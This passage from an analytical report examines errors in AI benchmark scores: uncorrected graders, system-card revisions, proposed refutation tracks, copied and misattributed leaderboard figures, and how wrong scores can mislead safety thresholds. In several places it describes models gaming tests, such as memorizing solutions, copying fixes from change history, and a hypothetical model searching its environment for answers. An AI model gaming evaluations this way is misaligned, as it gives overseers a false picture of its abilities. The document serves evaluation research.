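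People usually report faults in a harness or grader through the code repository. Anyone with an account can file an issue or offer a fix, and the exchange remains public, but only the maintainers can accept the fix. They may not reply, which happened to the outsider who audited SWE-bench Pro and to Liu with the two TAU-bench repositories. An accepted fix changes only future runs, so someone still has to re-grade the old outputs, replace the published scores and tell the people who copied them.

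A leaderboard's operators can do the first two of these, or add a note beside the old number, as HAL's maintainers did.

### Revised system cards

Only the developer can change a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, is one of the better-documented cases because it has a dated changelog on its second page. The entry for 11 June corrects "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrects the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, from maximum to high.

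The entry for 25 June contains two more consequential changes. Anthropic had described the model's alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in the detailed assessment, and changed the summary to match. For 16 days, the part of the card that most people read gave a higher risk level than the company's detailed analysis. The card had also described a change to the grading of a test called BenchCAD, which Anthropic admitted it had not yet applied to the published runs. It corrected the description and left the scores unchanged. Anthropic doesn't explain in the entry what the grading change was or how much it would have affected the scores.

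A reader who opens the card today can see that these passages changed, but someone who saved the first version has no reason to look again. Both entries correct Anthropic's own errors, and neither mentions the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The card's figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards, so a correction by one of them would reach the card only if Anthropic noticed it and issued another revision. OpenAI published a separate article retracting its advice to use SWE-bench Pro, which likewise leaves other companies' cards unchanged.

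### The case for a refutations track

Critics who find these routes closed or ineffective often turn to blogs and social media, which Schaeffer and colleagues call "digital frontier justice". Accusations there can spread without expert review, and the person with more followers may win. This can harm researchers whose work is sound. Researchers whose work is wrong can also avoid correction by pointing out that their paper passed peer review and the criticism did not, then waiting for people to lose interest.

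Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 for a method of training models on private data. Critics replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the proof's conclusion. Better reviewing might have caught this, but Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that conferences can improve reviewing enough. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, and NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade.

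One proposal is for the big conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, probably starting with a pilot. It would publish peer-reviewed challenges to influential papers, including challenges by the original authors, and link each one to the paper it criticises. Reviewers would look for rigorous evidence about a paper's central claims and reject complaints about minor details. The original authors could respond. The track would also cover papers whose results are reproducible but whose conclusions are misleading. For example, several studies predicted that AI models would degrade as they trained on the output of earlier models. Later researchers found little or no degradation when the training data also included real data.

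Schaeffer and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Conferences already publish critiques.** A 2021 paper that re-examined more than 16 well-known studies of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, even won an award at NeurIPS. They reply that such papers are harder to get accepted, since reviewers may not care about the original work or may have helped to write it.
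- **The track would encourage hostility.** People could use it for nit-picking, personal attacks or coordinated campaigns against well-known researchers. They take this seriously and rely on the review criteria and the authors' right to respond.
- **Critiques can be wrong.** The authors of one refutation had to revise it after finding errors in their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict standards and, if necessary, several rounds of discussion between critics and reviewers.

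These replies are reasonable, but they leave out reviewer workload, which the paper's own figures show is a problem. A new track would draw on the same overworked reviewers, and several rounds of discussion would take more of their time than an ordinary submission. The proposal would also miss most of the scores in question here. Launch posts fall outside a conference track, and reviewers might well consider one wrong number in a comparison table a minor detail.

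### What NeurIPS has adopted

NeurIPS published the proposal in its position paper track in 2025. The closest thing the conference has adopted since is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which began at ICLR in 2018 and invites researchers to try to reproduce published results. In May 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would "experiment with integrating" the challenge as an official track of that year's conference, which runs from 6 to 13 December. *MLRC 2026* describes the track as the first dedicated venue for such work at a major machine learning conference, and says that failures to reproduce a result will count as much as confirmations.

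NeurIPS has an official track for reproducibility papers, but it is not a full NeurIPS track. Under the *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) must accept a paper first, and the paper does not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings.

| | Proposed refutations track | Reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any serious flaw, including misleading conclusions | Whether results can be reproduced and whether they generalize |
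| Papers open to challenge | Influential machine learning papers of any age | Papers in top conferences and journals since 2025 |
| Review | By the conference, under special criteria | By TMLR, then a light check of suitability |
| Original authors | Invited to respond | No special role in the call |
| Notice on the original paper | A link to the critique | None in the call |

The disputed 2014 Doc2Vec paper is too old to qualify for the track. Tests of whether benchmarks are sound do qualify, so some leaderboard audits could be eligible. But a successful audit would add a paper to the literature without changing the leaderboard.

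Volunteers have meanwhile shown that AI agents can produce many challenges. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited people to use coding agents to try to reproduce that year's ICML papers and to publish a log of each attempt. According to a summary of Abid's post, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one claim that held up in 51% of the papers, and at least one that was falsified or contested in 23%.

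That 23%, or about 500 papers, may include papers whose results are correct, because some tests were smaller than the originals, some papers lacked the necessary files, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Someone would have to check each case before asking for a correction, and changing the published PDF would still require the volume editor's permission.

### Technical remedies

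Other proposals are meant to make scores easier to check and corrections easier to pass on, without relying on editors or reviewers. Most address a fault that auditors have demonstrated, but few people have tested whether the proposals work.

#### Version numbers on scores

Liu recommends that leaderboards state which version of the grading software produced each score. Versions matter, since even Sierra's correct and well-announced fix to the banking tasks in τ²-bench reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among 17 entries. Nobody appears to have tested whether a label stops people from comparing incompatible scores. LLM Reference's SWE-bench Pro list is a discouraging example, because it has notes but still ranks corrected and uncorrected scores together.

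#### Published differences after re-grading

A maintainer who changes a grader could publish every verdict that changed along with the new average, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. In Liu's re-grade of τ²-bench's airline tasks, 77 of 800 verdicts changed. If 40 had gone from fail to pass and 37 from pass to fail, the overall score would have moved by less than half a point. A list of changed verdicts would also have exposed the faulty telecom re-grade.

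Sierra has partly done this by publishing old and new scores for the banking tasks, so the remedy is practical. There is no evidence yet on whether trackers and later papers replace the old numbers when a maintainer publishes such a list.

#### The graded fraction

The graded fraction is the share of episodes on which the grader actually ran. If a leaderboard stores ungraded episodes as failures, the score t that full grading would give must lie in the range

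s ≤ t ≤ s + (1 − g)

where s is the published score and g is the graded fraction. The lower limit applies if every ungraded episode failed, and the upper limit if every one passed.

On HAL's airline test, the share graded (g) was 98% for Tool-Calling and 51% for Generalist, so missing grades could have hidden up to 2 points for Tool-Calling and up to 49 for Generalist. The two scores were only 13 points apart, so a reader who saw the graded percentages would have known not to trust the comparison. When Liu graded everything, 48 of the 351 pairwise comparisons among the 27 runs reversed.

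This is strong evidence that the graded fraction would have revealed one real error with almost no extra work. But the evidence is retrospective and comes from a single leaderboard, and the graded fraction would not reveal a grader that runs every time but gives the wrong verdict.

#### Retraction status that software can read

The best evidence that an automatic warning helps comes from Wikipedia, where a program called RetractionBot marks citations of retracted papers in articles' reference lists. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,181 such citations through the edit histories of 900 articles. Of these, 845 needed repair because editors had added them before the retraction, or after it without a warning in the text. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 and added a visible warning to 103, leaving 278 (33%) uncorrected. Half the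 citations in the main analysis took longer than 1,344 days (more than three and a half years) to correct.

Editors corrected citations faster once RetractionBot had marked them, even after Shi and colleagues controlled for factors such as how widely the paper had been shared on Twitter. The study was observational, so part of the difference may come from which articles the bot reached and when. The bot marks only the reference list, so a person still has to remove the claim or add a warning to the text. Papers with more academic citations took longer to correct, unlike the pattern Memon and colleagues found in journals.

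Similar warnings for AI scores would need a shared way to identify each score. Shi and colleagues could match retracted papers with Wikipedia's references because every paper in their data had a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign. A benchmark score usually has only a model name, a test name and a number, and each of these can vary between documents. The database by Batzner and colleagues has flags for disputed and retracted scores, but a tracker or model report would benefit only if it linked to the database's records. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format that lets software read how someone ran an evaluation, which could help match copies of a score to its source. The format is still only a proposal, and it would not help with the policy paper in the Heron example, which names no benchmark.

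## Why laboratories and score trackers keep publishing challenged scores

Most of the remedies above would help a publisher that wants to correct a score but lacks the information. OpenAI had the information in July 2026 because it had itself found the faults in SWE-bench Pro. It still published new Pro scores the next day. Publishers seldom explain such choices, so outsiders have to infer most of the reasons from what publishers include and leave out.

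### What score reports leave out

In August 2026 Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check how 41 documents disclose contamination. The sample contained 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by third-party testers. The coders looked for the five types of contamination described earlier, each of which survives the usual remedy for the type before it.

| Type | What reaches the model | Usual remedy | Reported in full | At least mentioned |
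|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test items | Keep the items private | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | Documents used to write the items | Check where the source material has appeared | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | News of the outcome | Ask about events after the training cutoff | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional | Many similar problems | Alter or regenerate the items | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired | Answers found during the test | Isolate the test and read the transcripts | 5% | 38% |

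The percentages are out of the 38 documents that remained after three exclusions. The last row is out of 21, since it applies only if the model can access something outside its weights. None of the 38 documents addressed all five types.

The coders judged each document only by the first capability score in its main text, so that they would treat a system card with fifty tests the same way as a report with one. They therefore gave no credit for careful checks on a card's third benchmark.

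The two coders often disagreed. The study measured their agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which in its basic form is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Across eight items, five on contamination and three on other test details, κ ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. One coder who repeated five documents reached 0.84 against their own earlier answers.

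Some of the low κ values understate how often the coders agreed. They agreed on about 79% of the documents for derivative contamination, but κ was zero because nearly every answer was "absent". They did disagree about acquired contamination, and 10 of the 18 remaining splits were about whether the question applied to the document. One author, who knew the study's hypotheses, settled the disputed cases. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general lack of disclosure is much harder to doubt.

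System cards disclosed the least. They gave full details of the harness and number of attempts 21 percentage points less often than benchmark papers did. Angulo and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they attribute the omissions to limited space, since a card covers dozens of tests. The study didn't examine whether authors mention faulty tasks or public challenges, but it suggests that caveats are often missing because the usual format leaves them out.

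Developers sometimes add caveats to their scores, so lack of space can't explain every omission. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points to two examples from April 2026. OpenAI put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's score on Pro to note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 that its screening had flagged some SWE-bench problems. Both companies published the scores anyway. OpenAI's July table, which followed a more serious finding, has no such note.

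### Five reasons to keep a challenged benchmark

#### Comparison with older models

A developer that drops a benchmark can no longer use it to compare a new model with its predecessors. OpenAI says in its July audit that it reports benchmark results with each release to track progress. A faulty benchmark can still track progress if its errors affect all models equally.

Anthropic defends Opus 4.7's score in a footnote, quoted by the blog ddxgz, by saying that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds without the problems that show signs of memorization. The blogger objects that nobody outside the company can check this, because Anthropic gave neither a list of those problems nor the score without them.

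OpenAI's July launch table allows a rough test of the defence. It has scores for seven models on both Pro and DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark from the company Datacurve.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.4% | 67% |
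| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 11.8% |

The two benchmarks rank these models in the same order in 16 of the 21 possible pairs. Each of the other five pairs has one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

One would expect this if models from the same developer share much of their training data and test setup, and therefore many of the same errors. The defence is therefore plausible when a company compares its new model with its last one, but weak when it compares its model with rivals' models, which is the main use of a launch table. Seven models are a small sample, however, and DeepSWE may itself have ranked some pairs wrongly. Angulo and colleagues also cite research in which the boost from contamination depended on a model's size, so errors may differ even within one family.

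#### Rivals' published numbers

Benchmark scores influence what companies buy. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that external scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. If a developer doesn't report a score on a familiar benchmark, its model will lack a score in comparisons that use it, and other people may publish one instead.

A developer that stops reporting a benchmark can still appear in its rankings with a number it didn't choose, as happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February, and a table of launch scores by R&D World (2026) has "NA" for the model on that test. But LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists it at 82.6%, from the independent tester Vals.ai, with a note rejecting another figure of 88.7% as not comparable. The tracker LM Market Cap gives "~72%". Avoiding this is a good reason to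 publish a score, but it doesn't justify leaving out a caveat.

#### No accepted replacement

OpenAI named no successor when it withdrew its support for Pro, although alternatives existed. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

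DeepSWE is also disputed. In its first published results, according to The Machine Herald (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 solved 54%, whereas Opus 4.7 had been ahead on Pro. Anthropic later criticised DeepSWE's hidden tests for fitting a single solution. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore each criticised a benchmark on which the other's model did better.

Developers also use private benchmarks, which are even harder to challenge. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without giving scores for rivals or describing how it chose or checked the tasks, so outsiders cannot audit the score. Trusted tests are scarce, but a developer can stop using a faulty benchmark before a better one exists.

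#### The cost of rerunning tests

Cost helps explain why developers rarely rerun older models or competitors' models. It doesn't explain why they publish new scores on a challenged benchmark, because producing those scores also costs money. Anthropic, for example, averages five attempts at each task, so one SWE-bench Pro score takes 3,655 attempts if the company uses the public set of 731 tasks.

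Leaving the broken tasks out of a saved result would take almost no effort, but a developer would need to know which tasks they are. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings without a label for each task. Another company would have to repeat the audit, whose human review alone took 1,430 assessments (five for each of 286 flagged tasks). OpenAI could spare others much of this work by releasing its labels.

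#### Commercial advantage

Developers use benchmark scores to sell models, and they choose which scores to emphasize. In its June preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI highlighted a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and promised fuller results at general release. Those results included Pro, on which Sol was about 15 points behind Fable 5. This suggests selective emphasis more than concealment. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a faulty test when they lead on it and to look for its faults when they trail.

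### Retiring a test that rivals lead

Several writers suspected OpenAI of the second. Willison connected the Pro audit with Fable 5's lead. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* noted that OpenAI publicised the audit as it released GPT-5.6. In China, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accused OpenAI of rejecting the test as soon as xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5. The Sina article was a repost that an AI tool had polished.

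The claim that OpenAI audited Pro in response to Grok's score doesn't fit the dates. LLM Reference dates xAI's score of 64.7% to 8 July, the day OpenAI's audit apparently came out. Five engineers could not have reviewed 286 tasks in response to a score published that day. GPT-5.5 had been behind on Pro since April. OpenAI could still have chosen when to publish a finished audit, and releasing it a day before a launch table showing a large deficit was convenient.

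The February retirement fits the suspicion less well. Steel's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, so OpenAI trailed by less than a point on the test it was giving up. It then recommended Pro, on which it later fell much further behind.

Other evidence suggests the decision was not purely self-serving. Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro three weeks earlier for a different fault: some models had copied the correct solution from a project's change history. In May, Datacurve had reported errors in Pro's grading, though it was promoting a rival benchmark. OpenAI did not endorse a replacement in July, even though Sol led on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench.

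The audit can be correct and still be part of a biased pattern. Suppose two equally good developers each lead on five of ten similarly flawed benchmarks. If one audits and retires only the five on which it trails, every audit will be accurate, but that developer will lead on all the benchmarks that remain. To test for this, researchers would need to record who led each benchmark when a laboratory retired it. OpenAI trailed both times it retired a SWE-bench benchmark, but two cases are too few to show a habit. Anthropic dropped Verified from its September system card after scoring 96.0% on it in July, so developers do sometimes abandon tests on which they lead. However, a nearly perfect score leaves little improvement to advertise.

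### How a score is copied

Many challenged scores appear in a document only because someone copied them from another document. Digital Applied (2026) points out that Anthropic's Fable 5 card uses competitors' own figures, and OpenAI's July table lists the same Pro scores for four Anthropic models as Anthropic's own documents. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it used an Opus 4.8 result from a lower effort setting on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 because no other result had been published.

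Copied scores keep the old value when the source changes. OpenAI first reported 58.6% for GPT-5.5 on Pro, and R&D World's June table repeats it. In July OpenAI listed the same model at 59.4%, with no footnote about the difference. Copies can also credit a score to the wrong source. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) credits the 58.6% to "Anthropic system card only", although OpenAI had published it about its own model. Readers would think that Anthropic had measured a competitor's model, and might distrust the figure for that reason.

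Sites that copy scores also sometimes attribute them to the wrong model. Anthropic's system card lists Mythos 5 at 80.3% on Pro and Fable 5 at 80.0%, but The Decoder gave Fable 5 the higher figure in its launch story. LLM Reference did the same, and explains in a note that the number had no star in the launch table that the two models shared. That error is only 0.3 points. CodingFleet, a site that offers access to AI models, made a larger one when it listed Fable 5 at 93.9% on Verified instead of 95%. The 93.9% score belongs to the older Mythos Preview.

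LM Market Cap lists Opus 4.8 at 80.8% on Verified, while Anthropic reported 88.6%. The lower number is Opus 4.6's score, so someone probably mixed up the two versions. The lower number makes Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 look like 14.2 points instead of 6.4. The same 80.8% also appeared beside Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, until LLM Reference identified it as Opus 4.6's score.

Trackers sometimes check a score against other trackers. LLM Reference rates its confidence in a Verified score of 78.8% for Qwen3.6 Plus as "high" and notes that two other trackers, BenchLM and LLM Stats, report the same number. Steel also lists the score and cites the developer's website as its source. If all four took the score from that website, their agreement shows only that they copied it correctly.

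### Whether trackers flag retired benchmarks

In November 2026 LLM Reference still labelled Verified "active" and described it as "the standard evaluation for agentic coding systems". The page ranks 104 models and gives 15 April as its last review date, seven weeks after OpenAI advised developers to stop using the benchmark. Steel's page is dated 22 March but includes models from April, so someone has added scores since. Neither page mentions OpenAI's advice.

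Both trackers give other warnings. Steel tells readers that sources may use different harnesses and time limits, and that the scores are most useful for ranking models within the benchmark. This again assumes that errors affect all models evenly, an assumption that is weakest for models from different developers. LLM Reference recommends its scores for "directional filtering" and keeps some self-reported scores from affecting its lists of the best models.

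LLM Reference's entries have fields for the harness, evaluator, date and confidence level, but none for challenges to the benchmark itself. These fields help a reader judge who ran a test, but not whether the test works. An independent rerun has the same limitation, because a second tester who uses the same faulty tasks will reproduce the same faults. Tech Jacks Solutions, for example, marks Fable 5's 95% on Verified as independent because it came from Vals.ai.

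Artificial Analysis acted faster, and replacing Pro in its coding index changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73. Pro had pulled down the GPT-5.5 setup's average, with a score of only 31 compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Artificial Analysis could fix this by swapping one part of an index, whereas a site that gives each benchmark its own page would have to mark the page as retired or take it down. That may be one reason such sites are slower, though neither LLM Reference nor Steel gives a reason.

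### Repaired tests under the old name

Some developers try to correct a benchmark without abandoning it. Qwen repaired Pro's tasks, and Ornith's makers marked cheating as wrong. Both are improvements, but they change the score in different ways. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of them faulty. A model passes 66 of the 80 sound tasks, 6 of them by cheating, and 4 of the faulty ones, so it scores 70. If the faulty tasks are repaired and the model then solves 16 of them, its score rises to 82. If cheating is marked wrong and the faulty tasks are left as they are, its score falls to 64.

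| Version of the test | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (66 + 4) / 100 | 70% |
| Cheating marked wrong | (60 + 4) / 100 | 64% |
| Faulty tasks removed | 66 / 80 | 82.5% |
| Faulty tasks repaired | (66 + 16) / 100 | 82% |
| Repaired, cheating marked wrong | (60 + 16) / 100 | 76% |

One model now has five scores, all correctly calculated. A competing model with 75% on the original test would rank above or below it depending on which version of the test each developer used.

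LLM Reference ranks Pro scores from different test setups together. It lists Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash at 63.3% on the repaired tasks, just below GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6% on the original tasks. It also lists Ornith-1.5-122B at 76.9% with cheating marked wrong, and the much larger Ornith-1.5-397B at 65.1% in an entry that doesn't mention that rule. Marking cheating wrong can only lower a score, so the rule can't explain the smaller model's lead. Either the smaller model is better at these tasks or the two tests differed in some other way.

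The ranking also rewards developers for not looking for exploits, because those that do, like Ornith's makers, lose points for every exploit they catch. Repairing tasks usually raises scores, because it removes tests that reject good solutions. A developer that repairs a benchmark for its own models could, even unintentionally, fix only the tasks that lower its scores most.

A new name prevents confusion only if people use the full name. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a separate set of 50 tasks based on the idea behind Meta's ProgramBench, while Anthropic reports results on 166 of the original 200 tasks. Anyone who calls all three "ProgramBench" will mix scores from different sets of tasks.

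Ganhotra proposes that developers publish two scores whenever part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, one for the full set and one for the clean part. The full score could still be compared with older models' scores, and the gap between the two would show how much the faulty tasks matter. But developers' clean scores would be comparable only if they all used the same list of clean tasks, and OpenAI has not released its labels for either version of SWE-bench.

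## How wrong scores distort judgments about AI risk

A company that trusts a wrong coding score may buy the weaker model, but it can usually switch later. Developers also use test results to decide what safeguards a model needs, and mistakes in those decisions could be much harder to undo. OpenAI warned in its July audit of SWE-bench Pro that flawed tests can give a false picture of what models can do, "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

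Faulty or badly summarised numbers get into arguments about AI risk, but cases where one changed a decision about safeguards are much harder to find.

### Where scores enter safety decisions

Several developers have committed to stronger safeguards if their models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Coding ability counted towards one of the framework's risk levels in 2024. In the article that retired SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI still described tracking and forecasting that ability as an important part of the framework. The July audit adds that test results inform decisions about deployment and safety. Neither article names a SWE-bench score that would trigger a safeguard, or a decision that OpenAI revisited after finding the faults. SWE-bench was therefore one input to a judgment, and OpenAI has not said how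 much weight it gave the scores.

Outside evaluators use developers' scores too. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

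Other people then use published risk assessments as evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a public scorecard of AI companies, records how each developer tests for dangerous abilities. One entry lists four biology and chemistry benchmarks, so a reader can look up whether anyone has found faults in them. Meta tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks, according to the model's entry, but disclosed neither its methods nor the scope of the tests, so nobody outside Meta can challenge the result.

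Forecasters also use developers' verdicts. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its two thresholds for automated AI research by the end of 2027. It based this partly on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which lists both as not reached. If a wrong score had contributed to that verdict, the error would carry over to the forecast, but critics would find no score there to correct.

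Benchmarks also appear in public arguments about AI policy. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay warning that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) highlighted evidence from inside the company that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to BestHub's *Anthropic Warns*, a second-hand summary, coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench supported the same trend. If the benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, it was being used in a risk argument months after OpenAI had retired it, but the summary doesn't specify the version. The summary is also not a careful source, since it states that the time models take to complete tasks is halving but gives examples of models completing longer and longer tasks.

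### Scores that are too high or too low

Contamination and gaming usually make a model look more capable than it is, while broken graders and weak test conditions usually make it look less capable. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that benchmarks might overstate or understate how far AI can automate AI research. Both kinds of error can also occur in a single benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, some tests rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores, and models had memorized some of the solutions, which raised them.

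The published score s is related to the model's true score t by

t = s − c + m

where c is the share of tasks that the model passed without having the ability, and m is the share that it solved but the grader marked wrong.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary hacking model, promises stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 60% of the 200 Lockpick puzzles. Its next model, Heron 2, passes 110 of them, or 55%. That score could be too high because Heron 2 copied 26 answers from a solutions file, or too low because the grader rejected 20 correct answers for their format.

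| | Copied answers | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles passed | 110 | 110 |
| Passed by copying | 26 | 0 |
| Solved but marked wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Puzzles truly solved | 84 | 130 |
| True score | 42% | 65% |

The developer sees 55% in both cases and doesn't add the safeguards. That decision is right if Heron 2 copied answers but wrong if the grader was too strict. If the developer knows only that the test could have either fault, up to these sizes, the true score could be anywhere from 42% to 65%. The threshold lies inside that range, so the developer can't tell from the test whether the safeguards are needed.

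Scores that are too low are usually the more dangerous error when a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards. A score that is too high leads to safeguards that the model didn't need, which cost money and may delay its release. A score that is too low can put a dangerous model into use without protection. Let H be the harm from leaving out safeguards that were needed, K the cost of adding them unnecessarily, and p the probability that the model is truly above the threshold. Adding them is the better choice on average when

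p > K / (H + K)

If the harm is nine times the cost, the developer should act whenever p is above 10%. A 25% chance that the grader was too strict would then be enough, even though the published score is below the threshold. Nobody knows the harm or the cost precisely, and developers and their critics would probably choose very different values.

The first of two important exceptions concerns comparisons with older models. A safety argument may rest partly on the claim that a new model is no more capable than one already in use. Heron's published score was 62%, but its true score was 47%. Anyone who still uses the published score will think that Heron 2, at 55%, is seven points worse. If the strict grader lowered Heron 2's score, its true score is 65%, which is 18 points better than Heron's. In that case, continued use of the inflated score hides a large increase in a dangerous ability.

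The other exception is tests of whether a model behaves safely, where a high score is reassuring. Contamination makes the model look safer than it is. A bad scoring rule can do the same, such as the one that produced the 99% score on the stereotypes test described earlier.

An invalid pass can also be evidence about risk. Heron copied 30 answers, so those passes don't show that it could solve the puzzles. But it searched its surroundings for the answers without being asked to, which is some evidence of how it would behave in a real network. A developer that corrects the score should therefore keep the record of how the model got around the test.

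### The Center for AI Safety's dashboard

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), one of the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, runs a public dashboard that compares leading models. *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes its leaderboards for text, vision and risk, which each rank models by average score on several benchmarks. CAIS runs the tests itself, so the dashboard avoids the errors that trackers make when they copy scores. The dashboard later adopted SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says this benchmark will help to monitor advances and "ground AI safety discussions".

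CAIS found that agents could look up the correct fix in a project's change history or on the internet, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub. It also warns that more powerful models may find other ways to game the evaluation. These precautions reduce undeserved passes, but they don't prevent correct solutions from failing badly written tests.

About a quarter of Pro's tasks have faults that hinder a correct solution, judging by the two reviews in OpenAI's audit. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in CAIS's run. If 24% of the tasks are faulty in this way, the model passed 75% of the others if it failed every faulty task (56.7 / 76), but only 43% if it passed them all. The true figure is probably closer to 75%, because the faulty tasks are hard to pass without luck or a memorized solution, although lenient tests elsewhere in the benchmark raise scores. A model could therefore be considerably better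 at programming than its place on the dashboard suggests.

CAIS's explanation of the switch to Pro has no warning about the tasks that OpenAI judged broken in July. It is unclear whether CAIS has changed the dashboard since then.

#### One harness for every model

To make the comparison fair, CAIS tests every model in the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives the model a command line and no other tools. It also ran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, to check its setup against the company's published scores.

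| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex, run by CAIS | Published by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The small nano model does nearly as well as GPT-5.4 in Codex, the better harness, where it trails by less than three points. In Terminus-2 it trails by 13, so someone who saw only those scores might conclude that it needs far fewer precautions than GPT-5.4.

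The harness also affects how rival models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by about six points in CAIS's runs, but trails it by about four in the companies' own figures (53.4% against 57.7%). Neither result is necessarily wrong. A common harness is better for ranking models under equal conditions, but for a safety threshold, the best score a determined user could get is usually more relevant. A bare command line may understate that score.

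#### A wrong answer key in a risk score

The dashboard's Risk Index averages six tests of undesirable behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. When CAIS launched it, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. One of the six tests uses Humanity's Last Exam to measure overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

Wrong official answers also distort this measure. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in each answer and is right 90% of the time. The exam's makers estimate that experts disagree with about 18% of its answers in biology, chemistry and health. If those answers are wrong, the grader will mark about 74% of the model's replies in these subjects correct (0.90 × 0.82), and the model will look overconfident by 16 points. For a model that reports 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time, the same faults would add about five points. The error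 therefore grows as models improve, and makes the most accurate ones look riskier than they are.

If those 16 points went directly into the Risk Index, they would raise it by less than three points, because the index averages six tests. The 18% estimate covers only some of the exam's subjects, so the real effect could be smaller. But a reader who sees only the average cannot notice the error.

### Anthropic's August risk report

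Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes such a doubling or expects one.

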